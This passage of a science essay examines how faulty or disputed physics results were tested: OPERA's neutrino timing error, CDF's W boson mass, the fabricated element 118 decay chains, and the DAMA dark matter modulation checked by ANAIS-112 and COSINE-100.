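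The statistical matching was an obvious possible source of error, so CERN changed the beam. From 22 October to 6 November 2011 it sent protons in bunches about 3 nanoseconds long and 524 nanoseconds apart, which let the OPERA team trace each neutrino to one bunch without a statistical fit. The beam was about 60 times weaker than usual, and the team kept only 20 neutrinos. These also seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds early, with a random uncertainty of 3.7 nanoseconds.

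The repeat ruled out errors from the fit, from the target heating up during a long pulse and from the monitor's response to long pulses. But the arrival times came through the same fibre and master clock as before, and the repeat gave the same wrong result with greater precision. It was replication only in the weaker sense of collecting new data with the same apparatus.

### A loose fibre and a fast oscillator

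In December 2011, during the winter shutdown, the OPERA team measured the fibre delay again by the method they had used in 2006 and found it 73 nanoseconds longer. By mid-February 2012 they had traced the difference to a badly seated connector, which let too little light through. The receiver at the lower end of the fibre turned each pulse into a voltage and registered it when the voltage crossed a threshold. With less light, the voltage rose more slowly and reached the threshold later. When the team reseated the connector, the delay returned to 40,994 nanoseconds.

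The late signal made the neutrinos look early because OPERA's software corrected for a delay of 40,996 nanoseconds when the true delay was about 41,069. The master clock was therefore about 73 nanoseconds behind, and every neutrino's time stamp was too early by that amount.

The second fault worked in the opposite direction. The master clock's oscillator ran fast by 0.124 parts per million, so the clock gained 124 nanoseconds per second until the next synchronisation. This made the time stamps too late, by an amount that grew from zero at the start of each 0.6-second cycle to 74 nanoseconds at the end. Correcting both faults changed the result from 57.8 to 6.5 nanoseconds. If nothing else in the analysis changed, the oscillator had offset about 20 nanoseconds of the fibre's error.

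The corrected lead of 6.5 ± 7.4 nanoseconds, with a systematic uncertainty of about 8, is compatible with zero. The short-pulse data gave −1.9 ± 3.7 nanoseconds after the same corrections. The original analysis gave the fibre delay an uncertainty of 1 nanosecond, which was reasonable when the delay was measured but did not allow for a connector coming loose later. A 73-nanosecond error also did not affect OPERA's main work, which only required matching neutrinos to pulses 10,500 nanoseconds long, so for years nobody had a reason to notice it.

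### Dating the fault with cosmic-ray muons

The connector was found loose in the winter of 2011–12, which left open whether it had been loose while OPERA was collecting its neutrinos. Evidence that it had been came from LVD, about 160 metres away. Cosmic rays striking the atmosphere produce muons, and the mountain stops nearly all those that travel horizontally. The rock is thinner towards the city of Teramo, however, and about one muon every four days passed through OPERA and then LVD. Zichichi (2012), in *Time-Shift in the OPERA set-up*, recalls that LVD physicists found this stream in the 1990s while looking towards the centre of the Galaxy, and traced it to the mountain before claiming anything about the Galaxy.

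A muon takes the same time to cross from one detector to the other in any year, so a change in the measured time between OPERA and LVD must come from one of the clocks. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, compared the two detectors' records of 306 such muons from 2007 to March 2012. The average difference was 577 ± 10 nanoseconds in late 2007. It stayed between 667 and 670 nanoseconds from September 2008 to the end of 2011, then fell to 567 ± 16 in early 2012, after the repair. LVD's three sections had separate clocks that stayed in step throughout, so the fault was in OPERA.

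Agafonova and colleagues calculate a shift of 73 ± 9 nanoseconds, which matches the fibre measurement almost exactly. The match depends partly on how they grouped the data. They counted May to August 2008 as part of the good period, although its average, 628, lies about halfway between the two levels. Without those months the shift would be about 90 ± 9, roughly two sigma from the fibre's 73. The grouping does not affect the date of the change, which OPERA could not determine from its own measurements. The neutrino data could not be used to date it either, because the speed analysis included only data from 2009 to 2011, when the fibre was already loose.

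The muons also confirmed the second fault. They arrive at random moments in the master clock's cycle, and their apparent flight time drifted through the cycle by 114 ± 14 nanoseconds per second, compatible with the 124 measured directly.

Zichichi called the muon comparison the first proof against faster-than-light neutrinos, and stressed that it did not depend on the distance from CERN. It also did not depend on the beam or the GPS link. It showed that OPERA's clock had been wrong by about the size of the claimed effect. This removed the evidence for the claim, but the comparison did not measure the neutrinos' speed.

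### Seven neutrinos in ICARUS

ICARUS tested OPERA's result directly with a tank of 760 tonnes of liquid argon, which gives off light when a charged particle passes through. During the short-pulse run it recorded seven neutrinos from the beam, and Antonello and colleagues published their timing in March 2012. The neutrinos arrived 0.3 ± 4.9 ± 9.0 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with the random uncertainty first. If all the uncertainties were independent, this would be about four sigma from OPERA's 57.8 nanoseconds. The actual disagreement was more significant, because errors shared by both experiments cancel when their results are compared.

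They shared a good deal:

| Part of the measurement | ICARUS and OPERA |
|---|---|
| Neutrino beam, beam monitor and timing at CERN | shared |
| GPS link between CERN and Gran Sasso | shared |
| Surface clock at Gran Sasso | shared |
| Distance survey | shared, with an extra measurement to ICARUS's position |
| Fibre delay from the surface | separate calibration, December 2011 |
| Underground clock and electronics | separate |
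| Detector and its light sensors | separate |

Both of OPERA's faults were in parts that ICARUS did not share. If the 60 nanoseconds had come from the GPS link, the survey or the beam monitor, ICARUS's neutrinos would have arrived early too, and the result would have looked like confirmation. Because they did not arrive early, the fault had to be somewhere between the surface clock and OPERA's detector, although measuring seven neutrinos could not identify the connector as the cause.

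ICARUS physicists had already tested the claim without timing the neutrinos. The theorists Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow had argued that neutrinos faster than light should lose energy by emitting pairs of electrons and positrons. The ICARUS team looked for such pairs in their detector and found none, which meant that the neutrinos could exceed the speed of light by at most 2.5 parts in 100 million, nearly a thousand times less than OPERA had claimed. Any timing error in OPERA's measurement would not affect this test, but the test depends on Cohen and Glashow's argument still holding if relativity fails.

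### The joint run of May 2012

CERN and the four Gran Sasso experiments agreed on a dedicated run from 10 to 24 May 2012, with bunches 100 nanoseconds apart. They also duplicated much of the equipment that the 2011 measurements had shared. CERN installed a second pair of GPS receivers and a new system that continuously tracks the delay along a fibre. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2012) reports that OPERA used that system to monitor its fibre and its oscillator, the two parts that had failed. *GPS-based CERN-LNGS time link for Borexino* (Caccianiga, Cavalcante and colleagues, 2012) describes a separate link to CERN that Italian and Spanish metrologists calibrated. Surveyors from Milan remeasured the Gran Sasso end of the distance.

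The results in nanoseconds, with the random uncertainty first, were:

| Experiment | Lead over light, May 2012 |
|---|---|
| OPERA | 0.6 ± 0.4 ± 3.0 |
| ICARUS | 0.10 ± 0.67 ± 2.39 |
| Borexino | 0.8 ± 0.7 ± 2.9 |

In *Precision measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, Antonello, Baiboussinov and colleagues (2012) cite a fourth measurement, by LVD, that also agreed with the speed of light. For their own measurement, they matched each neutrino to the bunch that put its speed closest to light's, so a 60-nanosecond lead would have appeared as a 40-nanosecond lag, but their data showed neither.

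These results agree with one another much better than their systematic uncertainties would suggest, because the experiments still had errors in common. Alvarez Sanchez, Barzaghi and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of CNGS muon neutrino speed with Borexino*, attribute 2.2 of their 2.9 nanoseconds of systematic uncertainty to delays at CERN, which affected every detector on the beam. The agreement between detectors is therefore weak evidence that the timing at CERN was correct. Better evidence is that all of them matched the value relativity predicts, since an undetected error of tens of nanoseconds could have produced that match only by canceling a real effect of the same size.

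### If OPERA had been the only detector

OPERA's physicists found the fault themselves by repeating an old calibration, a few weeks before ICARUS published. They would have found the problems with the connector and the oscillator without the neighbouring experiments. They could also have repeated the measurement in May 2012 with the connector in place and seen the neutrinos' apparent lead over light vanish. OPERA could probably have withdrawn its claim alone on much the same schedule, with the diagnosis about five months after the announcement and the corrected paper about ten months after it.

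But the team would have had no muon comparison, so it would have had to assume that the connector was loose from 2009 to 2011. Critics could also have suspected a bandwagon effect in the team's search for faults. ICARUS's result helps answer that suspicion, because ICARUS measured neutrinos travelling at the speed of light without needing any repair, although its physicists also knew what relativity predicted.

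Without ICARUS, and if nobody had found the loose connector, the OPERA team would have had a six-sigma result that their own short-pulse run supported and that MINOS, the nearest comparable experiment, was too imprecise to contradict. The seven neutrinos detected in ICARUS would have been enough to cast doubt on the claim even if nobody had ever found the cause.

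## A W boson mass that other experiments do not find

In April 2022 the physicists of CDF, one of the two detectors at Fermilab's Tevatron, published a mass for the W boson well above what theory and other experiments gave. Unlike OPERA's physicists, who found a loose connector in their apparatus and measured again, they could not take new data because the Tevatron had closed in 2011. More than four years after CDF published, nearly every other measurement points to a lower mass, but physicists have not agreed on any fault in CDF's analysis that would explain the difference.

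### Why the mass matters and how physicists infer it

The W and Z bosons carry the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay. The Standard Model predicts the W's mass from the Z's mass and the strengths of the weak and electromagnetic forces, with small corrections from particles that exist only briefly as quantum fluctuations. The top quark supplies the largest correction. An undiscovered heavy particle would add its own, so a measured W mass that disagreed with the prediction could be a sign of a particle too heavy for any collider to make. Physicists used similar calculations to estimate the masses of the top quark and the Higgs boson before anyone had found them. *The Higgs boson through the lens of electroweak precision data* (Fischer, Haller and colleagues, 2026) gives a predicted W mass of 80,355.8 ± 6.1 MeV.

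Physicists usually find the mass of a short-lived particle by adding up the energy and momentum of everything it decays into. This fails for the W at a proton collider. When a W decays into quarks, they produce sprays of particles whose energy nobody can measure precisely enough. When it decays into an electron or a muon, it also produces a neutrino, which escapes undetected. Physicists can estimate the neutrino's sideways momentum, because the sideways momenta of all the particles should add up to zero, but not its momentum along the beam.

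No single decay therefore gives the mass, and physicists read it from the pattern of millions of them. A W at rest gives half its mass, about 40 GeV, to the muon as momentum. The sideways part of that momentum cannot be larger, so the muons pile up just below 40 GeV and then become rare. A heavier W moves this edge upwards. The CDF team relied mostly on a related quantity, the transverse mass:

m_T = √(2 p_μ p_ν (1 − cos φ))

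Here p_μ and p_ν are the sideways momenta of the muon and the neutrino, and φ is the angle between them. The distribution of the transverse mass has an edge near the full mass of the W.

In practice the edge is blurred, because the W is moving sideways and the detector measures imperfectly. Physicists therefore simulate the pattern for many assumed masses and pick the mass whose simulation fits best. An uncertainty of 10 MeV is about one part in 8,000. The simulation has to describe the detector, the parton distributions, the W's sideways motion and the direction of its spin to that level, because an error in any of them shifts the measured mass.

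### The measurements

The CDF team spent ten years analysing about 4.2 million W bosons and measured the mass at 80,433.5 ± 9.4 MeV, the most precise value published up to then. It was about seven sigma above the Standard Model's prediction (Dumé, 2026, *New W boson mass measurement agrees with Standard Model predictions*).

| Source | Collider | W mass (MeV) |
|---|---|---|
| CDF, 2022 | Tevatron | 80,433.5 ± 9.4 |
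| DØ | Tevatron | 80,375 ± 23 |
| ATLAS | LHC | 80,366.5 ± 15.9 |
| CMS | LHC | 80,360.2 ± 9.9 |
| LHCb | LHC | 80,354 ± 32 |
| LEP experiments combined | LEP | 80,376 ± 33 |
| Standard Model prediction | none | 80,355.8 ± 6.1 |

LEP collided electrons with positrons, so its physicists knew the energy of each collision and needed no parton distributions. But they had few W bosons, and their uncertainty is too large to settle the disagreement. ATLAS's value comes from a reanalysis of its 2011 collisions, which first gave 80,370 ± 19 MeV.

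*High-precision measurement of the W boson mass with the CMS experiment* (2024), which *Nature* published in April 2026, reports the only other measurement with a precision close to CDF's. The CMS physicists used 117 million events in which a W seemed to have decayed into a muon and an invisible neutrino. They calibrated the muon momenta with the J/ψ, a particle of well-known mass that decays into two muons, and hid the W mass behind a random offset of up to 500 MeV until they had fixed their procedures. They also tested the method on the Z boson, whose mass was already known. The Z can decay into two muons, and when they treated one muon as a neutrino, they measured a Z mass 6 ± 14 MeV below the accepted value. This test would have revealed an error as large as the gap with CDF, provided that the error affected the Z and the W alike.

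The two measurements differ by 73.3 MeV. If their errors were independent, the uncertainty in the difference would be √(9.4² + 9.9²), or 13.7 MeV, and the disagreement would be about 5.4 sigma.

The detectors and colliders are different, but the errors are not fully independent. Both teams used parton distributions based on overlapping data and relied on theory for how the W is produced and decays. If a shared error shifted both masses in the same direction, 5.4 sigma understates the conflict. But the Tevatron collided protons with antiprotons, while the LHC collides protons with protons, so the same mistake in the parton distributions could also shift the two masses in opposite directions. The teams also used different sets of distributions, so part of the 73 MeV difference might have come from the choice of theory.

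### Putting the results on common theory inputs

A working group with members from CDF, DØ, ATLAS, CMS and LHCb set out to remove these differences. Amoroso, Andari and colleagues (2024), in *Compatibility and combination of world W-boson mass measurements*, describe its method. For LHCb, the group could fit the data again with the original software. For CDF, DØ and ATLAS, it wrote simplified simulations of the detectors, which reproduced each team's own simulated distributions to within about 2%. The group then proceeded in three steps:

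1. Generate W decays with an updated theory, pass them through the simplified detector, and fit them with the theory that the team had originally used. The error in the fitted mass is the correction to the published value.
2. Repeat this for every variation that a set of parton distributions allows, and record whether the experiments' masses move together or apart.
3. Average the corrected masses, with weights that take these common movements into account.

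The corrections to CDF's value were modest and partly cancelled each other. For the fit to the transverse mass, an updated treatment of the W's spin lowered the result by 9.5 MeV, and removing a limit on the simulated events lowered it by another 1.6 MeV. Replacing the old parton distributions with the set CDF had used for its published number raised it by 13.1 MeV. With all of CDF's fits combined, the corrected value was 80,432.1 MeV, only 1.4 MeV below the published one. CDF's use of an old version of an event generator to simulate W bosons therefore explains almost none of the gap with other experiments.

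The choice of parton distributions matters more. Across seven sets, CDF's mass ranged from 80,417 to 80,442 MeV, and it differed from the average of the other experiments by 3.6 to 5.2 sigma. The group preferred a set called CT18 because it agreed best with other measurements of W and Z bosons, though the probability of a match that poor was still only 1.5%. CT18 also has the largest uncertainties. Using it raises CDF's uncertainty from 9.4 to about 16 MeV, which shrinks the gap with CMS to roughly 3.8 sigma. Fischer and colleagues likewise put CDF almost 4 sigma from the other measurements on this basis, and that is a fairer figure than 5.4.

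One reason to doubt that the parton distributions are to blame is that the ATLAS and LHCb masses agree. LHCb detects particles at small angles to the beam, while ATLAS covers the region around the collision point. When the group switched from one set of parton distributions to another, the two masses tended to move in opposite directions, so a bad set would tend to make them disagree.

The other comes from DØ, which recorded the same kind of collisions as CDF at the same energy. With CT18, CDF's mass is 80,432.0 ± 16.1 MeV and DØ's is 80,372.0 ± 25.5 MeV, a difference of 60 MeV. The parton distributions contribute 13.4 MeV to CDF's uncertainty and 14.9 MeV to DØ's, and an error in them would shift both masses together. Without that common part, the expected spread is about 23 MeV and the disagreement is 2.7 sigma, which matches the 0.8% compatibility that the group calculated. Treating the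 errors as independent would give a spread of 30 MeV and a disagreement of only 2 sigma. The disagreement is not strong enough to show that CDF is wrong, since DØ could be wrong instead, but it makes a mistake in the theory of Tevatron collisions an unlikely explanation.

### A world average without CDF

In the group's first combination, made before CMS had a result, the measurements had a 0.5% probability of compatibility. Dropping CDF raised it to 91%, while dropping any other single result left it below 2%. In May 2026 the group added CMS and the improved ATLAS value. *Mass and Width of the W Boson* (Grünewald, Gurtu and Kretzschmar, 2026) reports a new probability of 0.06% with CDF and 96.9% without it. With CDF included, chance would scatter the results this badly about six times in 10,000 if every stated uncertainty were right.

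Their world average, 80,362.5 ± 7.7 MeV, therefore leaves CDF out. It lies 0.7 sigma from the Standard Model's prediction.

Removing a result because it disagrees with the others is close to what blind analysis is meant to prevent, and the ±7.7 is only right if CDF is wrong. A common alternative is to keep every measurement and enlarge all the uncertainties until they cover the disagreement. In the first combination, this would have widened the uncertainty on 80,394.6 from ±11.5 to roughly ±22. Amoroso and colleagues decided against it because it assumes that all the experiments underestimated some common error, which they thought unlikely. The average would also have fallen between CDF and the rest, at a mass that neither side's best measurements support.

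The five remaining results also agree slightly too well. Results with uncertainties of this size should scatter less than these do only about 3% of the time. The uncertainties may be too large. The LHC teams may also have been influenced by knowing roughly what mass to expect, though CMS, whose result carries the most weight, used a hidden offset that protects well against this.

### The CDF team's defence

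Ashutosh Kotwal of Duke University, who worked on the CDF measurement, has defended it in detail. CDF tracked particles in a drift chamber, a gas-filled cylinder strung with 30,240 wires that recorded each particle's position at up to 96 points. The team calculated each particle's momentum from the curve through these points, so an error in the assumed wire positions would cause errors in the momenta. The team located the wires using cosmic rays that crossed the whole chamber, and *Drift Chamber Alignment using Cosmic Rays* (2014) reports a statistical precision of better than a thousandth of a millimetre.

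In February 2025 Kotwal published a new check of how CDF's chamber might have been squeezed or bent. Duke Today's *Weighing in on a Puzzling Particle Heavyweight* (2025) quotes his conclusion that all possible shifts were "too small to matter", which leaves the momentum scale accurate to 25 parts per million. The gap with CMS is about 900 parts per million, so an error in the momentum scale could explain all of it only if the error were about 36 times the stated uncertainty. He argues in *The precision measurement of the W boson mass and its impact* (2024) that CDF's chamber is easier to calibrate than its rivals' trackers because it is a single volume of gas with no gaps.

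Kotwal does not claim to have shown that CMS is wrong. "We can't both be right," he told Duke Today, and he thinks it is too early to consider the question settled. CMS physicists are more confident. Christoph Paus of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told Dumé that the mystery is fading. Even Fermilab, which ran the Tevatron, claimed in the headline of its press release that new results from the CMS experiment put the mystery "to rest".

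Kotwal's check is useful, but it covers only one possible source of error, and Kotwal was on the original team. CDF's six fits, three for electrons and three for muons, gave results between 80,411 and 80,446 MeV, and even the lowest is nearly 50 MeV above the world average. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team calibrated its electron energies against momenta from the drift chamber. An error in the chamber would have shifted the electron results along with the muon ones.

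CDF's measurement of the W boson mass is probably wrong. If it were right, the measurements from DØ, ATLAS, CMS, LHCb and LEP would all be too low, and the Standard Model's prediction would be off by a matching amount. But this inference rests on the other results and doesn't identify a mistake in CDF's measurement, whereas OPERA's error was traced to a delay in a fibre.

### What anyone can still check

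Nobody can run CDF again, but its data survive. *Data preservation at the Fermilab Tevatron* describes about 9 petabytes of data on tape for each of the two experiments, and a computing system that Fermilab meant to keep usable through 2020 and beyond. Newswise's *Preserving the data and legacy of the Tevatron particle collider* says the purpose is to let scientists revisit a measurement or test new theory long after the experiments ended.

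Outsiders would find it hard to revisit this measurement. Jayatilaka (2013), one of the project's leaders, noted early on that its plan did not cover access for people outside the collaborations. Amerio (2015), in *CDF Data Preservation*, identified another weakness, which is that knowledge is lost as the collaboration shrinks. The raw files are of little use without people who remember how the detector behaved, and most of those people made the original measurement.

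The CDF team has in effect reanalysed part of the data already. Its previous result, from the first quarter of the collisions, was 80,387 ± 19 MeV. When the team applied its improved track reconstruction and newer parton distributions to those same collisions, the value rose by 13.5 MeV, away from the other experiments' results. Adding the remaining data raised the average by another 33 MeV. A new team could examine each of these steps and might find an error in the calibration or the fitting. But it could not record new collisions, or measure the working chamber again to test an assumption that can't be checked with the stored data.

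LHCb physicists are trying to make later measurements easier to revisit. *Electroweak physics and long-lived particles at LHCb* (2026) describes an analysis in which they first publish how often W decays produce muons at each value of momentum perpendicular to the beam, corrected for detector effects, and then fit the mass. Theorists can redo the fit whenever the parton distributions improve, without a simplified simulation of the detector. The first attempt, on two weeks of collisions from 2017, gave 80,369 MeV with an experimental uncertainty of 130 MeV, which is much too large to test CDF's result.

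## Element 118 and DAMA, two claims tested by building the experiment again

Nobody can collect new data with CDF, but physicists who doubted the next two claims could run comparable experiments. In 1999 a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California announced that it had made element 118, and rivals who already had suitable accelerators began looking for it that summer. DAMA, an Italian-led group, first reported signs of dark matter in 1997, but about two decades passed before anyone switched on new detectors good enough to test the claim.

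### Three atoms of element 118

An element's number is the count of protons in its nucleus. Physicists make the heaviest elements by firing one kind of nucleus at another until two fuse. In early 1999 the heaviest known element was 114, which physicists at Dubna in Russia had made a few months before. Earlier results suggested that fusion would become too rare for any existing machine to produce element 118. Physics Today's *Lawrence Berkeley Lab Concludes that Evidence of Element 118 Was a Fabrication* (2002) recounts that Robert Smolańczuk, a theorist visiting Berkeley, disagreed, calculating that krypton and lead might fuse perhaps 100,000 times more often than the usual extrapolation implied.

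The Berkeley team fired krypton at lead for ten days in April and May 1999. Magnets steered any fused nucleus out of the beam and into a silicon detector, which recorded where and when it stopped. A nucleus of element 118 should emit six alpha particles (two protons and two neutrons each) from the same spot, one after another, and end up as element 106. The team reported three such chains, detecting 17 of the 18 expected alpha particles.

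At least five laboratories could probably have tested the element 118 claim. Physics Today's *Element 118 Bows Out* (2001) lists four where physicists looked for the element: Berkeley itself, GSI in Germany, RIKEN in Japan and GANIL in France. Dubna, with its recent success, would make a fifth. GSI looked in summer 1999 and saw nothing. RIKEN saw nothing that autumn with a lighter isotope of krypton, or in February 2000 with the isotope Berkeley had used. The Berkeley team's own repeat in spring 2000 also failed.

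The misconduct report that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory completed in 2002 compares the number of krypton ions each group used. The Berkeley team had claimed four chains, one of them unpublished, from about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ ions. GSI and RIKEN together used 4.9 × 10¹⁸ and saw none. If every ion had the same chance of producing the element at all three laboratories, the chance that all four chains would appear at Berkeley is (1.6/6.5)⁴, or about 1 in 270. The investigators did not treat this as conclusive, because the production rate can depend sharply on the beam's energy. Both other groups had tried to match Berkeley's energy. RIKEN separated the fused nuclei in almost the same way as Berkeley, while GSI used a different method.

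### The chains that were not on the tapes

The failures elsewhere eventually led the Berkeley team to re-examine its own records. In January 2001 a separate group at the laboratory recommended an independent analysis of the old and new data, but nobody did one until June. Meanwhile the team ran the experiment again, and Victor Ninov, the 1999 paper's first author, announced a new chain. Ninov had been the only member analysing the raw data in 1999, but by 2001 several colleagues could search the files with their own programs, and they could not find his new chain. The three published chains were also missing from the 1999 files.

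Berkeley retracted the claim on 27 July 2001, 26 months after announcing it. *Non-Observation of the Production of Superheavy Nuclei*, the team's retraction, explains that the team went back to the data because later experiments had found no similar chains. The journal would not print a retraction without Ninov's signature, and did not publish a version until July 2002.

The investigators concluded that Ninov had fabricated the 2001 chain and at least one of the 1999 chains. Their clearest evidence is two printouts of the same data, made about two hours apart on 7 May 2001. Only the earlier one contains the chain. Each printout has a clock column that adds up the preceding time intervals, so a software fault in the middle would have thrown off every later entry. But the clock columns agree before and after the chain, which means somebody inserted it afterwards. For one of the 1999 chains,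 the investigators recovered successive drafts of a text file, with altered times and added particles. Ninov denied the accusation and suggested that someone had removed genuine events from the tapes. The investigators found no evidence of that, and the laboratory dismissed him in May 2002.

Reproduction, the weakest check, would have exposed the problem in 1999. A log from that April, almost six weeks before the team submitted its paper, shows that the analysis program had searched the files said to hold two of the chains and found neither. The investigators called it "incredible" that no colleague traced the chains back to the raw data, a task that took no special skill. Physicists at GSI and RIKEN had no access to the tapes, so they could show that something was wrong but not what it was.

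Replication would not have exposed a related problem at GSI, where Ninov had worked before. When GSI physicists reanalysed their 1994–96 experiments on elements 110 to 112, they found that two published decay chains were missing from the raw data. Ninov had been in charge of the original analysis. The other chains were genuine and the elements exist, so a rival who repeated the experiments would have confirmed the claims and missed the two false chains.

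Physicists from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and Dubna later made three atoms of element 118 with a different reaction, according to the New York Sun's *Researchers*, and put the chance of a misidentification below 1 in 10,000.

### How a yearly rhythm could reveal dark matter

Astronomers infer from its gravity that dark matter makes up about 27% of the universe's matter and energy, but nobody knows what it consists of. If it consists of particles, the Sun is moving through a cloud of them, called the halo, that surrounds the Milky Way. The Earth circles the Sun at 30 kilometres a second. In early June it moves in the same direction as the Sun and meets the particles at the highest speed, and in early December it moves the opposite way. The rate at which particles strike a detector should therefore rise and fall around its average by

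S(t) = S_m cos(2π(t − t₀)/T)

where T is one year, t₀ is about 2 June, and S_m is the size of the swing.

DAMA's physicists looked for this rhythm with crystals of sodium iodide containing a little thallium, which flash when a particle deposits energy. Most of the faint flashes come from ordinary radioactivity. The team counted them all and looked for a yearly change, without trying to pick out the ones from dark matter. Their first detector, DAMA/NaI, ran from 1995 to 2002 in the Gran Sasso laboratory, which also housed OPERA. Its successor, DAMA/LIBRA, had about 250 kilograms of crystal and ran until 2024.

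Martinez, Maruyama and Sarsa (2026), in *Dark Matter Searches with Sodium Iodide Detectors*, put the significance of DAMA's modulation at 13.7 sigma. Between 2 and 6 keV (a keV is a thousandth of an MeV), the modulation amplitude is 10.2 ± 0.8 counts per day per tonne of crystal per keV. For DAMA/LIBRA, that is about ten more flashes a day than average in early June and ten fewer in early December.

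Thirteen sigma rules out chance, but many things besides dark matter change with the seasons. DAMA's physicists reply that their signal has the features they would expect of dark matter. It peaks at about the right date and disappears above 6 keV. It is spread evenly over the 25 crystals and absent from events in which two or more crystals flash together, which a dark matter particle would almost never cause. They also checked radon, temperature, electronic noise, neutrons and muons, and estimated for DAMA/NaI that each effect was at least 100 times too small to explain the signal. Martinez and colleagues, who belong to the rival experiments ANAIS and COSINE, accept that the modulation is in the data and that no known background explains it.

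### Why other materials did not settle it

Most dark matter searches use other materials, such as liquid xenon or germanium. Martinez and colleagues write that the xenon detectors are more than ten million times as sensitive as DAMA's to the kind of particle most physicists were looking for, and have found no evidence of it. In September 2026, Howlett reported in *Have we finally found dark matter?* that the largest search had recorded one particle its physicists could not explain. A single particle cannot show a yearly rhythm, so it does little to support DAMA.

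To compare xenon with sodium iodide, physicists have to assume how heavy the dark matter particle is, how it interacts with each kind of nucleus and how fast the halo's particles move. Xenon would be a poor target, for example, if the particle interacted mainly with the spin of protons. Physicists have tested that possibility with detectors containing fluorine and again found nothing. A Korean group, KIMS, used caesium iodide to test whether the particles were striking DAMA's iodine, and ruled this out for particles heavier than about 20 GeV.

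DAMA's own data also count against the simplest dark matter models. The upgraded DAMA/LIBRA could detect flashes down to 1 keV instead of 2. Below 2 keV, the signal should have grown steeply if it came from particles of about 10 GeV, and shrunk if they weighed about 100 GeV. It rose gently instead. DAMA's physicists reply that uncertainties about the halo and the detector still allow a dark matter explanation. It is hard to prove them wrong when the assumptions can vary so much, but Martinez and colleagues conclude that the remaining models need fine-tuning to fit all the experiments.

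### ANAIS-112 and COSINE-100

A second sodium iodide detector avoids most of these assumptions, because dark matter should affect the nuclei in both detectors' crystals in the same way. Earlier groups had tried this, but with too little crystal or too much background. In one attempt, physicists lowered 17 kilograms of crystal 2,500 metres into the ice at the South Pole.

COSINE-100 ran in South Korea from October 2016 to March 2023. Three of its eight crystals performed badly, which left 61.3 kilograms for the analysis. The team surrounded the crystals with 2,200 litres of a liquid that also flashes when radiation hits it, to reject radioactive decays that set off both the liquid and a crystal. ANAIS-112 ran nine crystals totalling 112.5 kilograms in a laboratory under the Spanish Pyrenees from August 2017 to January 2026. Its team followed a blind procedure, according to *Annual modulation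 results from three-year exposure of ANAIS-112* (2021).

Neither experiment settled the question quickly. In the first COSINE-100 result, *Search for a Dark Matter-Induced Annual Modulation Signal in NaI(Tl)* (2019), S_m was 8.3 ± 6.8 in DAMA's units, which was compatible with both DAMA's signal and no signal. Later results are much more precise. The table gives the six-year figures for each experiment, with exposure in kilogram-years (one kilogram of crystal running for a year) and S_m in counts per day per tonne per keV.

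| Experiment | Exposure | S_m, 1–6 keV | S_m, 2–6 keV |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAMA | 1,126 for 1–6 keV; 2,462 for 2–6 keV | 10.5 ± 1.1 | 10.2 ± 0.8 |
| ANAIS-112 | 626 | −0.4 ± 2.5 | 1.1 ± 2.5 |
| COSINE-100 | 358 | 1.7 ± 2.9 | 5.3 ± 3.1 |
| ANAIS-112 and COSINE-100 combined | 984 | 0.5 ± 1.9 | 2.7 ± 2.1 |

*Towards a robust model-independent test of the DAMA/LIBRA dark matter signal* (Amaré, Apilluelo and colleagues, 2025) reports a conflict between ANAIS-112 and DAMA of 4.0 sigma for 1–6 keV and 3.5 sigma for 2–6 keV. COSINE-100 alone excludes DAMA's signal at about 3 sigma. Its 2–6 keV result, 5.3 ± 3.1, is weak evidence either way because it lies about as far from zero as from DAMA's value. *Combined Annual Modulation Dark Matter Search with COSINE-100 and ANAIS-112* (Carlin, Cho and colleagues, 2025) combines the two experiments and excludes DAMA's signal at 4.7 sigma for 1–6 keV and 3.5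 sigma for 2–6 keV, 28 years after DAMA's first report. *Hunting dark matter* (2026), a review of the field, lists no stronger exclusion. The ANAIS team has not yet published its full data set, which it expects to be sensitive enough to test DAMA's signal at 5 sigma.

The combined figure treats the two experiments as independent, but one company, Alpha Spectra, grew the crystals for both from similar powders, and the detectors have similar designs. If these crystals respond to dark matter differently from DAMA's, both experiments would miss the signal.

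The most likely difference is in the quenching factor, the ratio of the light produced by a recoiling nucleus to the light produced by an electron with the same energy. DAMA measured 0.30 for sodium, while ANAIS measured about 0.21 for its own crystals. A sodium recoil that appears at 2 to 6 keV in DAMA's crystals would therefore appear at roughly 1.3 to 4 keV in ANAIS's. Amaré and colleagues repeated their analysis in that range, found an S_m of 0.0 ± 2.3, and put the conflict with DAMA at 4.2 sigma. For the whole signal to fall below the 1 keV threshold, the factor in ANAIS's crystals would have to be under 0.05, about a quarter of the measured value.

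Amaré and colleagues still want better measurements of DAMA's crystals, because nobody knows whether all sodium iodide has the same quenching factor. Martinez and colleagues, two of whom also signed the ANAIS paper, are more confident that a difference in quenching factor cannot explain the disagreement. Their confidence seems justified for the 2–6 keV range. But the lowest-energy part of DAMA's signal, from 1 to 2 keV, would fall partly below the ANAIS threshold, so ANAIS cannot fully test it.

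### Pure crystals and unpublished data

Radioactive impurities inside the crystal produce much of the background, and DAMA's crystals were unusually clean. DAMA had developed them with a manufacturer, using special methods to purify the powders. Each kilogram of DAMA's crystals has 0.4 to 2.6 lead-210 decays per day, compared with 60 to 270 in the crystals of ANAIS and COSINE.

The effect on precision is easy to estimate. If a detector records *B* background counts per day per kilogram per keV, the random uncertainty in S_m is roughly

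√(2B / (exposure × energy range))

with the exposure in kilogram-days. For ANAIS-112, *B* is 3.23, the exposure is about 229,000 kilogram-days and the range is 5 keV. The formula gives 2.4 counts per day per tonne per keV, close to the reported 2.5. Working backwards from DAMA's uncertainty of 1.1 gives a background of about 1.2. A kilogram of DAMA's crystal was therefore worth more than two and a half kilograms of ANAIS's. The ANAIS and COSINE teams could make up for dirtier crystals only by running for years, and they could do it at all because DAMA's signal is so large.

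To check that they would have seen a real signal, ANAIS physicists simulated 20,000 copies of their experiment with DAMA's yearly modulation added, and their analysis recovered it without bias. The detector's efficiency would have had to vary by about 5% to plausibly hide the signal, and the measured variation was about 0.3%. The detector records more flashes below 3 keV than their background model predicts. They have not explained this excess, but it is constant over time, so it should not imitate or cancel a yearly modulation.

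Several groups have since matched the purity of DAMA's crystals. PICOLON, a Japanese project, did so in a 1.34-kilogram crystal, and the COSINE team has grown similarly pure crystals for a planned 200-kilogram detector.

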